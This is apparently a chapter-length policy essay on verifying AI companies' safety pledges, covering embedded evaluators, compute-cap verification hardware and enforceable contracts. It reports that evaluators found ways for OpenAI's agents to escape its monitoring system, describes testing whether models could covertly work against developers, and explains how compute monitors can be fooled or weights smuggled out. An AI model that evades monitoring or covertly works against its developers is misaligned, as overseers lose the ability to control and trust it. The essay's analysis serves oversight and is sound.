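OpenAI had tried a small version of embedding before Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had an escort on site and that their computers never left the building. They found several ways for agents to escape monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove material from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to say if it had. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

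Researchers from the same two nonprofits had trouble with both access and analysis when they investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator later complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

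In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whichever account is right, evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who are afraid to speak will tell them less.

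OpenAI signed its first embedded agreements on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One run; OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR proposed |
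| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's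 internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over whom the assessors meet and what they study. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the work is happening with credible partners but says that the access is nothing like an employee's. He also notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the biggest gap for anyone deciding whether to believe OpenAI's pledges, because the assessors may learn a great deal about its models without changing d for most of its promises.

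Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced an embedded evaluator by early December, though all three signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator. Google and Meta took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an industry-wide report that none of the companies had the right to approve. xAI has given METR access to models. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the White House said on 4 December that the industry would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027.

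### What the first large report revealed

In a report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. This work predated the embedded scheme and remained separate from it, but it is the best example so far of what close access can produce. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

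Outsiders could hardly have found this on their own. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from a single jump, the rate of progress had not changed, but the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusions, however, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for reaching them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports this and METR's acknowledgement that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to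 go faster. Both reasons seem sincere, but outsiders cannot tell how much redaction was necessary to protect the public from a faster race, because the same redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors.

Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with a pledge in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. This was her own interpretation, and Anthropic planned to publish an analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold. The evaluators gave outsiders evidence that the pledge had been triggered, but Anthropic kept the power to decide whether it had.

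### Following a rule and being safe

An evaluator can establish from records whether Anthropic waited 14 days. Evaluators are much worse at judging whether a model is safe, which requires predicting how it will behave in situations nobody has yet tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which it was run. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as researchers move from single models to groups of interacting agents.

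A company could keep every promise and still release a dangerous model if its promises were weak, or break a rule without causing any danger. The credibility of its commitments depends on checking whether it followed its rules, which is easier than checking whether its models are dangerous.

Evaluators can verify some pledges only by judging safety themselves. Checking the Seoul pledge about risk thresholds, for example, requires estimating the risks. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to do this. A confirmatory assessment examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. The first is cheaper but can miss whatever the developer failed to consider. Companies could avoid the need for a safety judgement by promising procedures, such as running certain tests and waiting a fixed time, but they might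 keep following a procedure after it has stopped measuring the danger.

Independent tests also need some secrecy, because a company that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass them. *Position* (2025), a paper on external evaluation, argues that evaluators and model owners both need privacy, and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. Researchers who work on company laptops in company offices probably have very little privacy unless the company agrees not to look at their work.

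### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though AI companies give it free access to models and computing credits. It relies on donations, and received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI has paid some outside assessors in money or subsidised computing, and says payment never depends on the result, according to Stan Ventures. OpenAI has a closer relationship with Goodfire, which it reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the new assessment looks much like contract work.

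An evaluator that refuses fees is still not fully independent, because it needs companies to let it in again. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR had earlier said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, all done under confidentiality agreements, was not an audit and provided no meaningful oversight.

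Other industries show how much the choice of auditor can matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

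In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect auditors. AI evaluation has no equivalent board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer.

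The Gujarat method would be hard to copy exactly because too few groups can do this work for random assignment to make much difference. A common fund is more practical. Companies could pay into it in proportion to their spending on computing power, and an outside body could choose the evaluators and decide when to replace them. In a signed letter, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Those conditions would help, but evaluators are still in a weak position if the company can decline to invite them back.

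Anthropic prefers to compare its scheme with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the scheme. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

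Bank examiners differ from METR's evaluators more in power than in numbers. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and their employer can fine the bank or restrict its business. Supervision can fail even with these powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its own staff had seen problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Bank examiners also keep most of what they find confidential, which is tolerable because the regulator can act on it. METR can impose no penalty, so it relies entirely on publication, and each redaction does more harm than it would in a bank.

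### What a rival learns

The public mostly wants to know whether a company is dangerous, while a rival that is thinking of slowing down wants to know whether the company has really slowed too. Recall the payoff table in which a firm holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is doing the same. Suppose OpenAI is 60 percent sure that Anthropic is keeping a pledge to pause, and an evaluator then reports that it found no breach. If evaluators never invent a breach, OpenAI's confidence should become

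$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\,(1-d)}$$

With d = 0.1 that is 62.5 percent, and OpenAI still races. With d = 0.65 it is 81 percent, and OpenAI holds back. The switch comes at d = 0.25, so in this case even a fairly weak inspection would be enough. (The numbers are invented, and a firm with the stronger temptation, T = 5, would race whatever the report found.)

OpenAI needs to know d for this calculation, so it has to know which systems the evaluators could see, how long they had, whom they could interview and what they were free to publish. A rival can therefore learn more from an honest list of the evaluators' limits than from pages of favourable findings, and a company that hides those limits loses much of the benefit of inviting evaluators in.

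A report can also reveal too much to a rival. OpenAI learned from METR's November findings that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. The public had good reason to want that figure, but in the race model, such news can raise the risk of disaster. Companies redact heavily because competitors' engineers can learn far more from a technical detail than a journalist can.

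A rival needs less than this. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each only that the other's pause is still in force. That would reveal almost no secrets, and METR could repeat it every week, whereas the November report took nearly three months. But its reliability would depend on how much of the company's computing METR can see, because a company could pause the training run that the evaluators watch and continue another one elsewhere.

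## Technical checks on computing power and training

To rule out a hidden training run at Anthropic, OpenAI would need some account of everything Anthropic's chips were doing, and Anthropic would want to give that account without revealing how it trains its models.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, examined how far AI developers can make claims that others can check. It called a developer trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough evidence for its claims. The report concentrated on claims that a system is safe, secure, fair or private. A developer's claim that it has trained nothing larger than a given model is harder to prove, because it covers everything the company's machines have done.

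Five years later, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside each other's data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They focus on chips because inspectors can find and count physical objects more easily than data or algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, and one source alone lists about a hundred measures. Most of this work concerns treaties between hostile states. Verification between two American companies is somewhat easier, since they often rent chips from the same cloud providers and neither has an intelligence agency to help it cheat.

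### What a limit on computing means

Suppose two firms agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a single training run. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that. A firm with 100,000 chips then performs

$$100{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4\times86{,}400\approx3.5\times10^{24}\ \text{operations a day.}$$

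If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a firm training on 100,000 chips would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and would reach 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. A firm with 10,000 chips would need 289 days to reach the cap, and one with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years. At this chip speed, an inspector who knows only how many chips a firm has can work out the earliest date on which it could break its promise to stay under the cap.

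In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explains that auditors must confirm both that the computing power they can see is used as the company claims and that the company has no other computing power they can't see. A method that checks only one of these leaves an obvious way to cheat.

### Counting chips and measuring power

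Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a register that records the owner of every advanced AI chip from the factory onwards, with inspectors checking serial numbers at random. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. The register would give inspectors an upper limit on the computing power of a firm's recorded chips, but it wouldn't show how the firm uses them. It would also miss chips sold before it began, and a firm could rent more under another name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can spread its work over several.

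Measuring the amount of computing a company uses is still the most ready to use of these methods. Cloud providers already keep billing records, which auditors could compare with the company's own figures, and electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much computing a large site does.

A chip's electricity use can also show what kind of work it is doing, because training repeats a cycle of calculations and updates that leaves a pattern in the current. Two studies in 2026 recognised training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell to 43 percent for one disguise that was new to the detector. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor to recognise permitted work and flag everything else. On one Nvidia H200 chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds.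 It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That result is impressive for a single chip running a small model. But if every chip in a fleet of 100,000 had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also depends on a recording that contains only the permitted work. In one of Kimpson's tests, a minute and a half of training slipped into a 28-minute recording made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. Nothing alerted the inspector, and the monitor still caught undisguised training, so an obvious test would not have exposed the fault.

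### Logging workloads

A company can also keep auditable records of how it uses its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database that lists, for every job, the chips and hours used, who ran it, which model and data it involved, and whether it was for research or for serving customers. Auditors would check the database, and the public would see only the totals. In the paper's hypothetical example, research on new capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's computing without pacing and 20 percent with it.

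The log has to account for all of the company's chip-hours, just as financial accounts have to balance. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a training run at the cap needs about 69 million. If the log covers only 150 million, the missing 66 million would be almost enough for a forbidden run. An auditor can find this gap without knowing anything about the company's models.

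A log that balances may still be false, since a company could record a research job as customer service. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, though this is only an estimate for a proposed system. If it means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company with 100,000 chips would need about 16 months of cheating to hide enough chip-hours for one training run at the cap. Companies could start using the basic method soon, because it is largely bookkeeping.

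### Saving and replaying training

Shavit's full proposal would let an inspector test whether the log is accurate. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model the chip holds and stores a *hash* of it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it is practically impossible to find different data that gives the same code. The company keeps the copy. The hash reveals nothing about the model, but it prevents the company from substituting another copy later.

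The company keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run, repeat the training from one saved version to the next, and check that they get nearly the same result. They can't expect an exact match because tiny hardware differences build up. They do this on a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, so a rival needs to learn only whether the company passed.

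Inspectors wouldn't have to look at many chips. Suppose a firm secretly uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. After 30 days, a chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one snapshot, so a randomly chosen chip has a 9.5 percent chance of holding evidence. The chance of finding some evidence among n chips is

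$$1-(1-0.095)^n,$$

which passes 90 percent at n = 24. One complication is that a snapshot proves nothing until the run has passed the cap. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, and suggests that inspectors who want to catch a run earlier set their threshold lower.

The method also seems practical worldwide. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch any training run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

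The plan's serious weakness is that a dishonest firm might forge a harmless training history that leads to the same snapshot. Researchers have already fooled earlier methods of this kind. The firm Shavit has in mind would be harder to stop than those researchers, because it knows the true history and may be willing to put more resources into the forgery than the original run took. Shavit left this problem open and suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret. Many existing chips also lack the security features the plan needs.

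Some engineers are now building simpler systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the company is building to check computations by repeating them, using a rack of H200 chips and devices that copy network traffic. This is the company's own account, and it includes no results.

### Hardware that attests what it ran

Some leading AI chips already have a feature called *confidential computing*. The chip runs a program in a sealed area, then uses a secret key stored in the chip to sign a statement identifying the program. Another company can check the signature and learn which program ran without seeing the data. This is strong evidence of what one chip ran, but it doesn't show what the developer's other chips were doing.

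The firm also has the chip in its own building. Shavit notes that security experts expect an attacker with unlimited physical access to defeat such protections eventually, so his plan includes inspections for signs of tampering. Rival states also worry that the manufacturer may have built in a secret weakness. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They also expect any new on-chip feature to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

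A more drastic idea is to make chips that can't practically train new models. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal from more than two dozen researchers for a pause of perhaps ten years, during which factories would make only chips for running existing models. Some of the researchers argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. Inspectors would have less to monitor as older chips went out of use. But no company can credibly commit to this alone, because it depends on governments controlling the factories.

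### Equipment that both sides can inspect

Verification equipment can be separate from the AI chip. Harack and colleagues think separate devices, such as network monitors, might take only several months of focused work to develop, partly because they can use older, simpler chips that both sides can examine.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design. It would put a gateway on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The gateway would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the company stored the traffic. Later the inspector would pick some hashes, and the company would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the work it declared explains that data. If the company has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200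 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Simple optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so the company can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them so neither side controls the result.

The gateway aims to stop a company from getting the results of a secret job out of the data centre, not from running the job. The design still has a large gap, because repeated computations don't match perfectly and a company could hide information in the small differences between its models' answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a company could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in less than three days. The design also depends on the building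 having no hidden connection. Nobody has yet built the complete device, though its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), by a LessWrong writer who says he is not an expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for verifying workloads aren't ready. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on. A company could then keep serving customers during a pause instead of losing its income, so the pledge would be much cheaper to keep.

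### Why a cap loses force

A cap on computing is useful only while computing is a good guide to what a model can do. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate). In three years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ today. To keep the same limit on ability, the cap would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵, which the firm with 100,000 chips would reach in under four days. A site with 1,000 chips, which inspectors could safely ignore under the original cap, would reach it in a year.

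Lifland adds that if firms delay training but continue their research, they accumulate unused improvements. Progress could then jump when training resumes, and someone could steal the improvements in the meantime. This is his main reason for preferring limits on research computing.

A cap on a single training run also misses much of the computing that now goes into a model. A firm could train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, then spend the same amount again on reinforcement learning and call that a separate run. Shavit foresaw firms splitting a long run into short ones, and suggested requiring every run to start from random weights. That would rule out the ordinary practice of training an existing model further, so a better rule would count all the computing that has gone into a model and its predecessors. Even that rule would leave out inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions.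 A model can often give better answers when it works on a problem for longer, and its answers can become training data for the next model.

Companies may also be able to divide a training run between sites. Ten data centres with 10,000 chips each have as much computing power as one with 100,000, but from outside each would appear to be running something a tenth of the size. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that splitting a run will reduce efficiency only slightly, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. Automatic detection of training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several providers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

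### Which pledges are easiest to check

How easily inspectors can check a pledge depends largely on how many chips it would take a firm to break it in a way that matters. The table uses the same firm, with 100,000 registered chips, and the same 30 days of snapshots. It assumes that inspectors recognise forbidden work when they find it. The first three breaches are invented examples.

| Pledge | Chips used in the breach | Chips to inspect for a 90 percent chance of finding it |
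|---|---|---|
| No training run above the cap | 10,000 | 24 |
| No more than a fixed share of computing for capabilities research | 5,000 over the limit | 48 |
| No use of a new model to build its successor for a set time | 500 | About 480 |
| No research on a banned method | 8 | About 26,000 |

The cap on a large training run comes first because a breach is big and the inspector only has to measure a quantity. A limit on the share of computing used for capabilities research is also fairly easy to check, because a small hidden job barely changes the total and a rival can tolerate that. But the firms must agree on what counts as capabilities research, and some safety work also makes models more capable. The limit also restrains a company less as its computing grows. A firm that cuts this research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing will be back at the original amount once its total has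 grown 3.3 times. Pledges to spend a share of money are weaker still, unless the company says what the money must buy.

A waiting period is hard to verify because auditors have to show that the model did no forbidden work in the meantime. According to Lifland, this requires accounting for all the company's computing and separating internal from external use. Auditors must also make sure that the company isn't getting research help from a publicly released model, whether its own or a competitor's. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives them little time, since a chip has only a 75 percent chance of saving a snapshot in that period, and inspectors would need to examine about 610 chips instead of 480. The longer wait that Amodei wants in law would be easier to check.

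A ban on a research method is by far the hardest commitment to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, and an inspector who found one would still have to recognise a banned idea in the code. Some ideas become easier to detect later, because researchers often have to test them at a larger scale to learn whether they work.

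Scher lists 28 ways to check such a ban, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. Neither needs new technology. He suggests as a model the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who knows that eight of 100,000 chips are hidden could expose them without anyone having to inspect the rest.

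## Contracts and money held as security

An engineer who reveals eight hidden chips shows that her employer broke its promise, but the employer suffers only the consequences that others can impose. A contract can set in advance what the employer would lose and give a particular person the right to collect it. Very few of the promises AI companies have made to the public are contracts.

### When a public promise binds

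In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised in English newspapers that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product three times a day for two weeks. It added that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and sued. The company's lawyers argued that the advertisement was just sales talk, but in 1892 the Court of Appeal ordered the company to pay, partly because the judges took the deposit as evidence that the promise was serious.

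Carlill had everything that an English or American court looks for in a contract. The company made an offer and she accepted it. In return, she took the trouble to use the ball, which lawyers call *consideration*. The terms were definite, she was the person entitled to the money, and a judge could remedy the breach by ordering payment.

Amodei's "we would stop" meets almost none of the requirements for an enforceable contract. Nobody gave Anthropic anything in return, no judge could tell when the company's leaders had changed their minds, and nobody in particular could claim that Anthropic had promised them anything. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without an exchange if the promiser should have expected someone to rely on it, and that person did so and was harmed as a result. A rival that paused because of Anthropic's pledge could try this argument, but it would have to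 persuade a judge that it was reasonable to rely on a voluntary policy that Anthropic had already rewritten several times.

Informal promises can fail in court even when large sums have changed hands. Elon Musk donated about $45 million to OpenAI in its early years and later sued, claiming that it had abandoned its founding commitments. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked at a hearing that this was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). She found only emails, with no contract or gift document that set out terms, according to Courthouse News. *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes her ruling that those emails did not amount to an express contract, though she let Musk argue that the parties' conduct implied one. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to decide that his remaining claims had missed a three-year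 deadline, so it never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise (Fortune, 2026).

In 2016, when Altman was negotiating a donation of computing power, Musk replied that "gifts are only as good as the T&C", according to an email among the exhibits described in Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The exhibits also show his co-founders worrying about his own promises. In 2017 Musk wanted control of a new for-profit company and said that he would give it up later. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that once the company was making real progress he would choose to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary", which is an example of time inconsistency. An aide's notes record that they wanted an "ironclad agreement". Altman later testified that Musk was unwilling to sign one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’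 OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

### Deeds, beneficiaries and exchanged promises

A company that wants to bind itself can fix most of these defects. Under English law it can sign a *deed*, a formal document that binds the signer even if it gets nothing in return. The other side then has 12 years after a breach to sue, instead of the usual six. English judges will award damages for breaking a deed, but they will not normally order a company to carry out a promise it got nothing for. Many American states no longer give formal documents this special force, so a company there would need to get something in return for its promise.

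The drafters should also identify someone who may enforce the promise. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider sue if the contract gives them that right and identifies them by name or description. The outsider need not exist when the parties sign. An AI company could therefore contract with a university today to pay a fund that will be set up in 2035. American courts also let intended beneficiaries sue.

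The simplest exchange is of one promise for another. If OpenAI promises to wait 30 days before using a new model in its research, and Anthropic promises the same, each has given the other something and each can sue. (Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, however good their motives.)

The contract should also allow plenty of time to sue, because a breach may stay hidden for years. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 set a time limit for suing of up to 20 years. Under a clause like that, a claimant who discovered a breach after four years would still be in time to sue, unlike Musk.

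### What a judge can order

English and American courts usually award damages, which only make up for what the injured party has lost. That works well for an unpaid invoice but badly for a promise to hold back a model, because nobody can say what a rival would have earned if both firms had waited. In 1986 New York's highest court refused to award a company 20 years of profits from managing a domed stadium that a county had agreed to build but never built, because the judges thought the profits too speculative. Profits from AI models that don't yet exist would be much harder to prove, since stadiums were already an established business.

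The parties can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach, as long as it isn't a penalty. English judges are fairly willing to enforce such sums. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. He had caused no direct loss, but the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free. A developer that has slowed its own research has a much stronger interest in its rival's restraint, so a court might uphold a large sum. American courts more often ask whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss.

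The English rule applies only to sums due for breaking a contract. The drafters could therefore replace the fine with a fee, so that the contract allows the company to release its model early if it first pays $20 billion. Judges look at the substance of such clauses and might still treat a crudely disguised fine as a penalty. The clause also gives the company a right to release early, though it won't want to use that right if the fee is high enough.

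Sometimes a court will order a company to do what it promised. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made such an order in 1967 for the widow of a coal merchant. The merchant had handed his business to his nephew, who agreed to pay the widow £5 a week after the merchant died but soon stopped. Damages would have been trivial because the merchant's estate had lost nothing, so the judges ordered the nephew to pay the widow. The Windfall Clause would have the same form if a company promised one party that it would pay another.

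Judges are much less willing to supervise a business. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain reopen a loss-making shop, although its lease required it to trade there until 2014. Courts would probably also be reluctant to enforce a promise to "maintain strong safeguards". They find it easier to forbid a definite act, so the company should promise not to release a model until a named laboratory has finished a named test.

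The parties can also send disputes to arbitrators, private judges whom they choose and pay. They can pick people who understand machine learning. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce most foreign awards. England's Arbitration Act 1996 lets arbitrators order a party to keep its promise as well as to pay money. But arbitration is usually confidential, so other rivals might never learn of a breach. An AI pledge should therefore require the arbitrators to publish their decision.

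### Contracts with gaps

Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it does not specify what the parties must do in some situations that might arise. Every long contract is incomplete to some degree. Oliver Hart developed the theory of incomplete contracts with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. They showed that the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open can be very valuable. They also distinguished what the parties can see from what they can prove to a court. For example, two AI companies might both know that a model is dangerous but be unable to prove it to a judge.

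Someone drafting a contract in 2026 has to choose terms that will still work in 2035. "Windfall" is the easiest to define, because O'Keefe and colleagues tied it to profit as a share of the world economy. But a company might take its gains in a form that accountants don't count as profit, for example by using its best AI for its own research instead of selling access. "Safe" is the hardest to define. A list of tests would be easy to apply, but a model in 2035 might pass them all and still be dangerous in a way the list didn't cover. A phrase like "reasonable precautions" could cover new dangers, but the company and its rivals could each expect a judge to read it in their favour.

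The parties can instead appoint someone to decide later. If they appoint a panel, a company might try to block the decision by refusing to choose its member. In a 1982 case, a landlord had given its tenant the right to buy a property at a price to be set by two valuers, one chosen by each side, and then refused to choose its valuer. The House of Lords held that the tenant could still buy at a fair price determined by the court. A court is less likely to step in this way when the contract depends on the personal judgement of particular experts, as a contract about AI safety might, so the drafters should name a substitute to fill any empty seat.

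### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on an event that is hard to define. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the companies agreed that its commercial rights would not extend to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work. They defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract became public only this year, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

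Lawyers could argue about every part of that definition. A model might outperform the average accountant but not the best one, do most office work but no physical work, or do the work well at ten times the cost of a person. The contract left such questions to OpenAI, which alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

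*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the clause's successive wordings. In 2023, the companies reportedly added a profit threshold, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This gave Microsoft considerable protection, since OpenAI did not then expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

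A profit figure is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. OpenAI might earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that fell well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn little because rivals had built it too. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would lose its share of revenue if the panel confirmed AGI, but would keep its rights to models and products until 2032. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with the panel's decision or in 2030, whichever came first. The 2030 date was a sensible precaution, because it would end the access even if the panel never reached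 a decision. The announcement did not cover who would choose the panel.

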